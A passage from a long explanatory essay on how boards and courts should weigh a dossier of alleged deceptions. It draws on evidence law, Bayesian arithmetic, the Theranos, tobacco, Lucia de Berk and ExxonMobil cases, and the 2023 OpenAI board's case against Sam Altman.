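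The rules also deal with cropped screenshots. If one side introduces part of a statement, Rule 106 lets the other side insist that the jury immediately see any other part that fairness requires, and since December 2023 it can do so even if that part is hearsay. If a lawyer showed jurors the message "Just tell them it's on track", the other side could make that lawyer show them the question it answered.

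Summary charts are admissible under Rule 1006 when the underlying documents are too numerous to examine conveniently in court. Those documents must themselves be admissible, and the other side must have a chance to inspect them. A chart that only helps to explain an argument falls under Rule 107, and jurors normally can't take it into deliberations. A chronology of dates, senders and quotations could be evidence, but adding a column headed "Lies" would make it argument.

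An official finding can be easier to use than a private one. In a federal civil case, Rule 803(8) makes a hearsay exception for factual findings from a public body's legally authorised investigation, unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. No equivalent exception covers a law firm's report to a board. If the directors adopt the report, people suing the company may be able to use it against the company, but the company can't use it against the chief executive on that basis.

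### Allegations read as a whole

A 1995 US statute requires investors who allege securities fraud to state facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), shareholders said that the chief executive of Tellabs, a maker of network equipment, had assured them that demand was strong while it was falling. The Supreme Court held that judges must consider all the alleged facts together rather than test whether each is sufficient alone. They must also consider innocent explanations, and the suit can proceed only if the inference of scienter is cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference.

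A tie at that stage therefore goes to the investors. Justice Scalia objected that if a jade falcon vanished from a room that only two people could enter, nobody would call the inference against either one strong. When the case returned to the appeals court, Judge Richard Posner found it hard to believe that no senior manager had known what was happening to the company's most important product, and allowed the suit to continue.

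Posner's conclusion concerned only what the investors had alleged, but his method also suits a dossier. An honest explanation, like the accusation, should be judged against all the incidents together. Twelve separate excuses for twelve incidents are less likely to all be true than any one of them is, but a single explanation for all twelve, such as a faulty forecasting system, may be quite plausible.

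English civil courts admit evidence of other incidents more readily. Michael O'Brien spent eleven years in prison for the murder of a Cardiff newsagent before the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction. He sued the police and wanted to show that officers in his case had used similar improper methods in other investigations. In *O'Brien v Chief Constable of South Wales* (2005), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, let him do so. The judge must first decide whether the other incidents make a disputed fact more or less probable, and Lord Bingham thought it obvious that they can. If they do, the judge may still exclude them, for instance because they would distort the trial, cause unfairness or take too much time.

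English civil law has no general equivalent of Rule 404's ban, so a judge could in principle hear evidence about the chief executive's expenses. The judge would probably still exclude the evidence, because a dispute about old hotel bills would take time and reveal little about the audit. The English approach is probably the better model for a board, which has no jury to protect.

The US Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) covers certain crimes, including mail and wire fraud, when they form a "pattern of racketeering activity". A pattern requires at least two such acts within ten years. In *H.J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell* (1989), telephone customers alleged that the company had bribed Minnesota regulators to approve high prices. The lower courts dismissed the case because the bribes all served one scheme. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a single scheme can contain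 a pattern if the acts are related and amount to, or threaten, continuing criminal activity. Acts are related if they share features such as purpose, participants, victims or methods. They are continuous if they extend over a substantial period or are likely to go on.

Scalia thought this about as helpful as telling people that "life is a fountain". It is vague, but it helps identify a common fault in dossiers. If the chief executive repeats her assurance about the audit to three directors in one afternoon, the statements are closely related but form a single episode. Listing them as three lies shows very little about her conduct over time.

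### Fifty years of cigarette documents

The US government sued the main cigarette companies under RICO in 1999. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case for nine months without a jury, and in August 2006 issued an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. She found that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine, "light" cigarettes and other subjects. She reached these findings by comparing the companies' private documents with their public statements, topic by topic.

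In January 1954, for example, the companies denied in a newspaper advertisement that there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". Eleven months earlier, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had reviewed the published research and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. The two documents are close in time and subject, but Teague's paper doesn't show who in management had read it or agreed with it.

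A private record and a public statement made decades apart prove less about individuals. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote privately that "nicotine is addictive". In 1994 the company's chief executive told Congress that he believed it was not. Because the memo records someone else's view, an investigator trying to prove that the chief executive lied would need to show what he had read or heard himself.

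On appeal, the companies argued that Kessler had pooled what different employees knew to create an intent that no single person had. The appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009 without endorsing pooling. It held that she had enough evidence to infer that the executives responsible for the statements knew they were false. The volume of internal research supported that inference, because people who ran a cigarette company for years would probably have learned what its own scientists thought about cancer. It would be much easier to believe that a chief executive didn't know about one cancelled audit.

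Even this archive was incomplete, because Philip Morris managers had failed to keep emails that Kessler had ordered the company to preserve. In 2004 she fined the company $2.75 million and barred those managers from testifying.

After proving a pattern, the government still had to show that the deception would continue. The appeals court had ruled in 2005 that RICO's civil remedies could only prevent future violations, so the government couldn't recover the $280 billion it wanted from past profits. Kessler found that the companies were likely to go on deceiving people, partly because they had done so for so long. She ordered them to stop using terms such as "low tar" and to publish corrections, which began to appear in newspapers in 2017. At this stage, a judge may openly predict future conduct from past conduct, as a board does when deciding whether to keep a chief executive.

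### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos and ran it until 2018. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani was its president. Prosecutors accused them of deceiving investors and patients, and two juries heard largely similar evidence in separate trials, each lasting nearly four months.

| Charges | Holmes's jury | Balwani's jury |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
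| Fraud on three investors who bought shares in late 2013 | No verdict | Guilty |
| Fraud on three investors who bought shares in 2014 | Guilty | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Four counts of fraud on patients | Not guilty on three; prosecutors dropped the fourth | Guilty |

According to Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's opinion for the appeals court, in the *Appendix* (2026) to Balwani's Supreme Court petition, prosecutors alleged seven kinds of false statement to investors, about the technology, the company's finances, its demonstrations, the pharmacy chain Walgreens, the US military, the use of other manufacturers' machines and endorsements by drug companies. Because these were parts of the alleged fraud rather than "other acts", the prosecutors didn't need Rule 404(b) to present them together. How broadly an accuser defines the accusation therefore affects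 which incidents a court will hear.

Documents helped show that several of the statements were false. In November 2013, when Theranos was spending up to $2 million a week, Balwani warned Holmes that only $15 million in cash remained. One investor who bought in 2014 received documents that projected a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015, but the company reported income of less than $2 million for that year. Holmes admitted that she had put drug companies' logos on favourable reports about the technology. She had described those reports to Walgreens as the companies' independent validation. Witnesses from the companies said they had neither validated the technology nor authorised the use of their logos.

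The verdict gave no reasons, though some jurors later explained their decisions in interviews. The split matches how much contact Holmes had with the people deceived. Investors had dealt with her directly, whereas patients had mostly seen advertisements and test results. The evidence linked Balwani to both groups. The three investors from late 2013 had all owned shares for years, so jurors may have doubted that her latest statements influenced their decisions. Holmes's jury had heard a recording from December 2013 in which she told investors that Theranos was "doing a lot of work for special operations command". General James Mattis testified that the military had never put the device into the field. Balwani's jury convicted him over the same three investors without hearing the recording.

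The convictions don't prove every statement in the indictment, so anyone citing the case as an example of a pattern should say which people the jury found Holmes had defrauded.

In *USA v. Holmes* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld both sets of convictions in February and amended its opinion that December. Its main criticism concerned former laboratory directors, whom prosecutors had called as ordinary witnesses. Judge Nguyen held that some of their testimony was expert opinion, which the trial judge should have tested for reliability first. One of them, Kingshuk Das, had analysed the company's quality-control data and concluded that its own device, the Edison, was unfit for clinical use. But a junior employee, Erika Cheung, could properly testify that the machine kept failing its checks and that this led her to distrust it, because reaching that conclusion takes no expertise.

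The errors didn't change the outcome, partly because the witnesses would easily have qualified as experts. Other employees had described the same faults, and Das's opinion concerned only one of the kinds of false statement. A dossier should likewise rely on more than one source. If every incident in it depends on the same colleague's word, one successful attack on that colleague undermines them all.

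Holmes also objected to a government inspection report on the laboratory, because it dated from January 2016, after the statements to investors. The trial judge admitted it only as evidence of her state of mind, and told the jurors that breaking laboratory rules didn't make her guilty of fraud. Nguyen approved, reasoning that if Holmes knew the laboratory's condition in late 2015, she was more likely to have known it earlier. But her later knowledge is only weak evidence of this, since an honest chief executive might also have learned of the problems from the inspectors. Testimony from employees who said they had warned Holmes at the time was far better evidence.

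The jury also heard that Theranos had later voided every patient test run on the Edison. Rule 407 normally prevents lawyers from using later safety measures to prove wrongdoing, so that people aren't punished for fixing problems. Nguyen held that the rule didn't apply because the trial judge had, in effect, found that the company hadn't acted voluntarily. A board should likewise consider whether a correction was voluntary. A chief executive's admission of her own mistake is some evidence of honesty if she makes it before anyone discovers the mistake, but very little if she makes it the day after an auditor does.

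The hearsay rules also kept out evidence that Holmes wanted. Balwani had told the SEC that he "owned" the company's financial model and that she might not have known most of its assumptions. He refused to testify at her trial, so her lawyers offered what he had told the SEC under an exception for statements that expose the speaker to criminal liability. The court excluded it because building a financial model isn't a crime and he had not accepted responsibility for the projections that investors saw. The ruling is a sensible reading of the exception, but a board with the same evidence should read the whole transcript, because it bears directly on what the chief executive knew.

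The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. Holmes has approval to move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to Faheid (2026), *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*.

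## How strongly a set of incidents shows a pattern

The rules of evidence determine which incidents a jury may hear about, but not how strongly those incidents show a pattern. Jurors and directors usually judge that by intuition. Working through the arithmetic once, even with invented numbers, shows where their intuition is likely to go wrong.

### From five incidents to a probability

Suppose that before the directors open the dossier, they think that about one chief executive in ten habitually deceives the board, so the odds that theirs does are 1 to 9. By "habitually" they mean that she misleads them about roughly 30% of the bad news she receives. Other chief executives appear to mislead their boards about 10% of the time, because they forget, have poor information or occasionally lie.

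An apparent deception is therefore three times as probable if she is a habitual deceiver as if she isn't, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3. The directors multiply the odds by this ratio for each incident. After one incident the odds are 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. After five independent incidents they are 243 to 9, or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

Now suppose all five incidents come from one former colleague who fell out with her. The directors think there is an 80% chance that he would tell such stories if she were a habitual deceiver, and a 20% chance if she weren't, because he is bitter and may be exaggerating. Together, his five stories have a ratio of 4, so the odds are 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. Fifty stories would hardly be better evidence than five, since someone who would tell five unfair stories would probably tell fifty. The ratio can't exceed 5 as long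 as there is a 20% chance of hearing such stories about an honest executive.

A 31% probability would not support a finding that she habitually deceives the board, even on the balance of probabilities. It might still justify replacing her, as the earlier comparison of costs showed.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. If each of the five independent incidents has a ratio of 2 rather than 3, the probability falls from 96% to 78%, and at 1.5 it is 46%. If the directors start by assuming that only one chief executive in a hundred is a habitual deceiver, five incidents with a ratio of 3 raise the probability to 71%. Nobody has measured any of these figures for real chief executives, so a board shouldn't print "96%" in a report. The arithmetic is more useful for finding which assumption the conclusion depends on.

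### Five incidents, or five reports of one

Incidents are independent if, whether the directors assume she is honest or dishonest, learning that one happened doesn't change how likely they think the others are. Entries in a dossier often aren't independent because several come from the same source. The table shows who saw the event or made the record behind each of five entries in the invented dossier.

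| Entry in the dossier | Where it came from | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Her email cancelling the security audit, and her assurance to the directors the next day | Company server and a recording | One incident |
| A director's complaint in September about a cancelled payment test, and her apology | Company server | One incident |
| The finance manager's message that she "does this all the time" | The head of security told him about the audit and the payment test | Nothing new |
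| A newspaper article citing two people familiar with the matter | Probably the head of security and the finance manager | Nothing new |
| A memo to the board summarising the concerns of "several colleagues" | The compiler had read the article and the finance manager's message | Nothing new |

If the starting odds are 1 to 9, two independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, bring them to 9 to 9, or 50%. A director who counted all five entries as independent incidents would calculate a probability of 96%.

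Investigators can find shared sources by asking each witness what they saw themselves and whom they spoke to before giving their account. Shared mistakes can also reveal a shared source. If two people say that the board met on 4 March when it met on 3 March, one of them probably got the story from the other, or both read the same wrong document. A message written before any dispute began can't be based on the dossier.

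Separate events with separate witnesses can still share a cause, as when several wrong figures all come from the sales team's inflated forecasts. The first wrong figure might have a likelihood ratio of 3, but the later ones would have a ratio near 1. The ratio for each later incident should take into account what the directors already know about the earlier ones. This can make a later incident stronger evidence, as her promise in September does for her conduct in March.

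### What a long search will find

Even independent incidents mislead if the compiler chose them for being bad. Suppose a compiler dislikes an honest, careful chief executive and checks 2,000 of her statements. If 0.5% of what she says turns out to be wrong, the compiler should expect to find about ten apparent falsehoods, and the number would usually fall between 4 and 17.

The compiler then picks the five worst and sends them to the board. A search of this size would turn up at least five errors by an honest person about 97% of the time, so finding five has a likelihood ratio of barely more than 1. Even if every error is genuine and every document authentic, the directors have learned almost nothing about her honesty in general. They might have learned something about one statement, if the records prove she knew it was false when she made it.

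The total number of apparent falsehoods would help distinguish an honest executive from a habitual deceiver. If a habitual deceiver would have produced about forty in 2,000 statements, a total of ten is strong evidence of honesty and a total of forty is strong evidence of deception. A dossier that gives only the five worst examples omits this total.

Incidents can also be selected by time period. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* that if 1,000 events occur at random over a year, there is a more than 93% chance that at least one day will have eight or more of them, although the chance for any particular day is below 1%. Someone compiling incidents who notices that the executive made eight errors in one week and builds a theory around that week may be explaining a cluster that arose by chance.

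### Lucia de Berk

The Royal Statistical Society commissioned the report by Green and colleagues as guidance on cases in which investigators suspect a nurse or doctor of killing patients. Its most instructive case is Lucia de Berk, a Dutch paediatric nurse. When a child in her care died suddenly, her hospital declared the death unexpected. Colleagues had already gossiped about her difficult childhood and striking personality. Hospital officials then identified eight more deaths or resuscitations during her shifts as medically suspicious, and investigators linked her to more such incidents at hospitals where she had worked before.

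A court convicted Lucia de Berk of four murders and three attempted murders in 2003, and an appeal court raised the number of murders to seven in 2004. The investigators had some weak toxicological evidence and her diary, in which she had written of "a very great secret" and a "compulsion" on a day when a patient died. She said the compulsion was reading tarot cards.

The statistical evidence came from Henk Elffers, a law psychologist whom the court consulted. He compared the number of incidents during Lucia de Berk's shifts with the number an innocent nurse would experience by chance. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) reproduces the data he used.

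| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 | 1,734 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 | 201 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

The nurse Lucia de Berk worked about 12% of the shifts and was present at just over half of the incidents. The statistician Henk Elffers calculated a 1 in 342 million probability that an innocent nurse would be present at so many.

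He reached that figure by calculating a probability for each ward and multiplying the three, which is a mistake. A nurse with an ordinary record, one that half of all nurses would match or exceed, would get a probability of 1 in 2 for each ward. After twenty wards, her record would look like a one-in-a-million coincidence. Likelihood ratios avoid this problem because an ordinary record has a ratio of about 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. When Gill and colleagues pooled the three wards but kept Elffers's other assumptions, they got about 1 in 3.8 million.

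Elffers also wrongly assumed that every nurse was equally likely to experience an incident during a shift, and that incidents in different shifts were independent, as Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) point out in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*. Nurses differ in how readily they call a doctor, and hospitals assign them to shifts according to their skills and circumstances. One very ill patient can also account for several incidents. When Gill and colleagues let the rate of incidents vary from nurse to nurse, they found from the same data that a nurse with 201 shifts would experience fourteen or more incidents by chance about 1 time in 49.

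The assumption behind that figure is generous to de Berk. It implies that if you chose two nurses at random, there would be a two-in-three chance that one had at least twice the other's rate of incidents. Gill had also campaigned for a retrial. But even smaller differences between nurses would make the original figure absurd, and Green and colleagues say that the probability may have been as high as 1 in 25.

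The data had worse flaws than the arithmetic. Investigators relied partly on the memories of people who knew de Berk was the suspect, and they discarded incidents that had happened outside her shifts. The hospital's director also did not tell them that the children's ward had had even more incidents two years earlier, when it had a different name. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts explicitly classified incidents as suspicious because she had been present. A dossier on an executive can be circular in the same way if its compilers count incidents as deceptive because the executive was involved.

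A court acquitted her in 2010, after further medical evidence emerged. The judges who convicted her said they hadn't relied on the statistics, but Gill and colleagues note that they still invoked what was "very improbable" in their verdict. Leaving the number out of a judgment doesn't remove its influence on the judges, and directors who agree to disregard a dossier they have read are still influenced by it.

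Even a correct calculation would have given only the probability of so many incidents if she was innocent, not the probability that she was innocent given so many incidents. Murderous nurses are so rare that Green and colleagues put the starting odds against any given nurse being a killer at millions to one. If the odds are five million to one against, and a cluster of deaths is a million times more probable if the nurse is a killer, the probability that she is one is still only about 17%.

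The case against a chief executive doesn't start with odds like these, because misleading a board is far more common than murder. But investigators could create the numbers against an executive in the same way. An unusual number of patients died under the English doctor Harold Shipman, who was a real killer, but the police found too little evidence to charge him in their first inquiry. The case grew stronger when they later found suspicious changes to patients' wills in his favour, lethal doses of sedatives and falsified medical records, none of which depended on anyone's judgment about which deaths looked odd.

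### Counting fairly

Someone compiling incidents can prevent much of this by deciding what to count before reading the records. Another person could apply the criterion "every statement to the directors about security testing between January 2024 and April 2026" and get the same list, which isn't true of "statements that concerned me." The compiler should also write down in advance what makes a statement a deception, including how much evidence is needed that the speaker knew it was false.

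The dossier should then state how many statements the compiler examined and include the contrary cases, when she reported bad news that would have been convenient to hide. Her true statements about routine matters, such as the date of the next meeting, don't count because even a habitual deceiver would have no reason to lie about them. In the invented example, a habitual deceiver is candid about 70% of such bad news and other executives about 90%, so each candid report has a likelihood ratio of about 0.78. One such report is weak evidence against habitual deception, but many together can be strong evidence.

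| Occasions when she had bad news to report | Apparent deceptions | Candid reports | Probability that she habitually deceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 96% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 88% |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 38% |
| 40 | 5 | 35 | 0.4% |

The five incidents in every row could be the same five documents, so a board that receives only those documents can't tell which row applies. The calculation assumes that occasions are independent, but real ones tend to come in runs, so the last figure overstates the certainty, although its direction is right.

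Someone other than the compiler should decide which statements were deceptive, preferably without knowing what the compiler thinks. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which forensic pathologists read about a child's death. The pathologists were more likely to call it a homicide if they learned that the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if they learned that the child was white and in a grandmother's care. Some commentators defended the pathologists because a carer's identity can be relevant. Green and colleagues reply that a court will consider that context itself, so it will count the context twice if the expert has already included it. They recommend that experts see only what they need for their own question, and add that telling people to be unbiased is not enough.

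A board can replace the executive's name with a letter and mix in other officers' statements, but its readers still need the full threads and related records. The readers shouldn't see the dossier's title or its other incidents. Two of them should classify the same sample separately so the committee can see how often they disagree.

The guidance also recommends that independent experts look for explanations other than misconduct and chance, because people inside the institution may prefer to blame an individual. The directors have a similar interest in blaming an executive. If they went two years without asking about security tests, their own inattention is one explanation for what they weren't told, and they have a reason not to suggest it.

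### ExxonMobil's private and public documents

A well-known attempt to measure a pattern from documents concerns a company rather than a person. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, published in 2017, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes of Harvard's history of science department compared what the oil company and its predecessors said about climate change in different kinds of documents. They examined 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 paid advertisements in the New York Times that looked like editorials.

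They classified each document by whether it acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real and caused by humans. To avoid judging in hindsight, they treated doubt that warming was real as reasonable up to 1990 and doubt that humans caused it as reasonable up to 1995, the years in which the UN's climate panel reached those conclusions. One of them classified all the documents. Both then independently classified a random 36 and agreed on the overall position of 89% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.85.

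Among documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12% of the advertisements did, and 81% expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

ExxonMobil objected to how the Harvard researchers chose the documents. InsideClimate News, which had itself published many of the internal papers, reports the objections in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice-president, wrote that the researchers had examined a tiny share of the advertisements, "cherry-picked" by the campaign group Greenpeace. He also said that they had compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's documents, although the two were separate companies until 1999.

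ExxonMobil had also commissioned a review of the study from Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, one of her objections was that the people who classified the documents already had a view on the answer. ExxonMobil's page *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) quotes a 2015 tweet in which Oreskes asked whether Exxon had deliberately misled the public and answered "Of course they did!" The page describes the study as part of a coordinated campaign by activists.

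In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that at most 4% of the two companies' advertisements in the newspaper took any position on climate change, so the relevant set was bound to be small. They had attributed each advertisement to the company that placed it. They also cited a 1983 Mobil report that noted considerable scientific uncertainty but warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could raise the earth's temperature.

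Supran and Oreskes properly addressed the sampling objection in an addendum to the original study, for which they and eight research assistants screened 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% expressed doubt and 21% acknowledged human-caused climate change. Supran and Oreskes think this reinforces their finding. The gap between the advertisements and the scientific papers is somewhat narrower than in the original sample, but still very large. From 1972 to 2009, the share expressing doubt was lower, at 51%, because later advertisements more often acknowledged the problem, though usually only by implication.

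The complaint about separate companies had some force against the original headline, but the addendum weakens it by citing Mobil's own papers and advertisements the merged company placed after 1999 that expressed doubt. The comparison is also limited because only 4 of the 20 internal documents that took a position come from 1989 to 2004, the period of the original advertisements. It is therefore weak evidence of what the people who approved an advertisement in 1997 had read.

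The objection about blindness stands. Supran and Oreskes replied that ExxonMobil had paid Neuendorf and that her review had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Those are reasons to read her review sceptically, but it could still be right. Their high rate of agreement doesn't answer the objection either, because two people who share an opinion can agree and both be wrong. The assistants screened the new advertisements for relevance, but Supran and Oreskes still classified the positions themselves.

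Still, bias seems unlikely to have produced a gap as wide as 83% against 12%, especially since anyone can check it. Supran and Oreskes published supporting quotations for every document, and the company had invited people to read its papers and decide for themselves. Outsiders can rarely check an internal dossier this way because only the board can see the documents, so a blind reader matters more there.

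### How far past dishonesty predicts more

A dossier also relies on the idea that people who have deceived before will do it again. The classic evidence is *Studies in Deceit* (1928), in which the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave some 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, such as by changing their answers when marking their own tests or exaggerating their results in athletic contests. The correlation between a child's behaviour on one kind of test and on another was only about 0.2. If half of the children cheated on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that 60% of those who cheated on one also cheated on the other, compared with 40% of those who hadn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

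Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty depends mostly on the situation. Later researchers reanalysed the data and found a modest general tendency as well. Such a tendency can exist even when single acts correlate weakly. If any two tests correlate at 0.2, a standard formula implies that the average of ten tests will correlate with the average of another ten at about 0.7. A broad, fairly chosen sample is therefore a much better guide to a person than one lie, though only for situations like those in the sample.

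Some people lie much more than others. Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and a colleague surveyed 1,000 American adults in 2010 and found that about 60% reported telling no lies in the previous day, while about 5% told half of all the lies. In a British survey of nearly 3,000 people that Serota and Levine published in 2015, roughly one in ten were prolific liars, who reported about six white lies and nearly three big ones a day. Both surveys relied on self-reports, and most of the lies had nothing to do with boards. They give some support to the idea that a minority of people deceive habitually, but they can't confirm the invented starting odds of 1 to 9.

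Workplace records show a larger effect. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. They also found that advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct. That works out to about seven times as likely as advisers with clean records, because the average includes the offenders.

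About 0.6% of advisers acquire a new misconduct record in a given year. Past offenders are five times as likely to, but that is still only about 3%. The records also cover more than lying, including settled complaints about unsuitable investments. Some of the repetition may reflect the firms that hire past offenders, or closer scrutiny by clients and regulators.

Two studies link some conduct outside work to corporate misconduct. Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith (2015) compared executives at companies that had committed accounting fraud with executives elsewhere. Executives with a legal record, which could be as minor as a driving offence, were more likely to have committed fraud, but expensive tastes did not predict an executive's own fraud. John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana (2019) used leaked data from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, and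 found that companies whose chief executive or finance chief had used the site were more than twice as likely to engage in misconduct.

If 5% of comparable companies committed misconduct, a doubling would raise the figure to 10%, and nine out of ten of the website's users would still be running companies that had done nothing wrong. A likelihood ratio of about 2 is weaker evidence than a single relevant email can provide, and a board would have to search someone's private life to get it. The link may also come from something the researchers couldn't measure, such as a taste for risk, that affects both website use and company misconduct without making an executive more likely to lie to directors.

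All of these studies compare groups, so they can inform a board's starting odds but can't show that a particular statement was a lie. A board that uses an old expenses scandal to raise those odds should not count it again as one of the incidents. The children's results also suggest that what the chief executive told the same directors the last time a security test fell through is probably a better guide to what she told them about this one than anything she did at another company or at home.

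## Applying the steps: the case against Sam Altman, 2023 to 2026

Directors learn most about a chief executive's candour from their own past dealings with that person. By November 2023, most of OpenAI's board thought its dealings with Sam Altman justified removing him. The board dismissed him on Friday 17 November, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors' evidence included a 52-page memo by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who was also a director and voted for the dismissal.

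The board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the president, worked at the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board, and Brockman resigned that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Sutskever signed the staff letter asking for Altman's return, and Altman was back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

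A lawsuit brought the memo under close public scrutiny. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued Altman, Brockman, the company and Microsoft, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business for their own gain. Lawyers for both sides questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows how he put the memo together.

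### How Sutskever put the memo together

Sutskever collected the evidence at the outside directors' request. He had already told them what he thought of Altman when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He was therefore looking for material to support a view he already held, which is a reasonable way to answer such a request but a poor way to find out whether the view is right. He testified that he was "pretty careful" and that he wanted to paint a picture from many small pieces of evidence.

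On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Only the first is an accusation of dishonesty, but the memo mixes all three. For example, one passage concerns conditions that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic, had set while he was at OpenAI. Sutskever explained that he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. That may have been bad management, but by Sutskever's own account it deceived nobody, so it doesn't belong in a count of lies.

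Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. Both fears are understandable, but a board that plans to act on a document needs to make sure it keeps a copy. Lawyers still had copies of this one. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which his lawyers had not handed over by the time of the deposition. Musk's lawyer complained about this, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that nobody had asked for it.

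Most of the screenshots, and possibly all of them, came from Murati. Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo, and he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before it went to the directors. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him whether he had spoken to the people the memo named. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported; Brad Lightcap, the executive who was the source of a story about Altman's previous job; or Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati. Asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He had fully believed what Murati told him. The memo suggested that the directors talk to two other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had.

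By 2025 he had changed his mind about this, though not about Altman. Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that altered his opinion about one of the episodes, and he said no. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", but he still thought secondhand knowledge could be very useful as "an invitation for further investigation". On the day the directors received the memo, its value was as a reason to investigate further.

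Sutskever's accounts of how long he gathered evidence against Altman differ. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified at the trial to gathering it for about a year. In his deposition, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, but that the directors asked him for screenshots after they had begun talking. The difference matters because a longer search finds more bad messages, whatever the executive is like. Both versions may be partly right, and the dates on the screenshots and on D'Angelo's request would show which is closer to the truth.

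### Four of the accusations

**The safety board.** One section of the memo is headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The DSB, or deployment safety board, reviews OpenAI's models before release. The model in question was GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023. The alleged lie was about Jason Kwon's opinion, not about whether the model was safe.

Sutskever could not support the claim himself. All the screenshots in the section came from Murati. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had believed at the time that he knew, but only secondhand.

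Murati's own testimony is much better evidence. Jurors in Musk's case saw her video deposition on 6 May 2026. Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. A lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, and she answered "no". Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reports that she then checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* adds that she made sure the model went through the board anyway.

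The memo and the testimony are one source, because both give Murati's account. She has now told the story herself, under oath, to lawyers who could question her. This removes the risk that Sutskever misunderstood her, but she may still have misunderstood Altman or Kwon.

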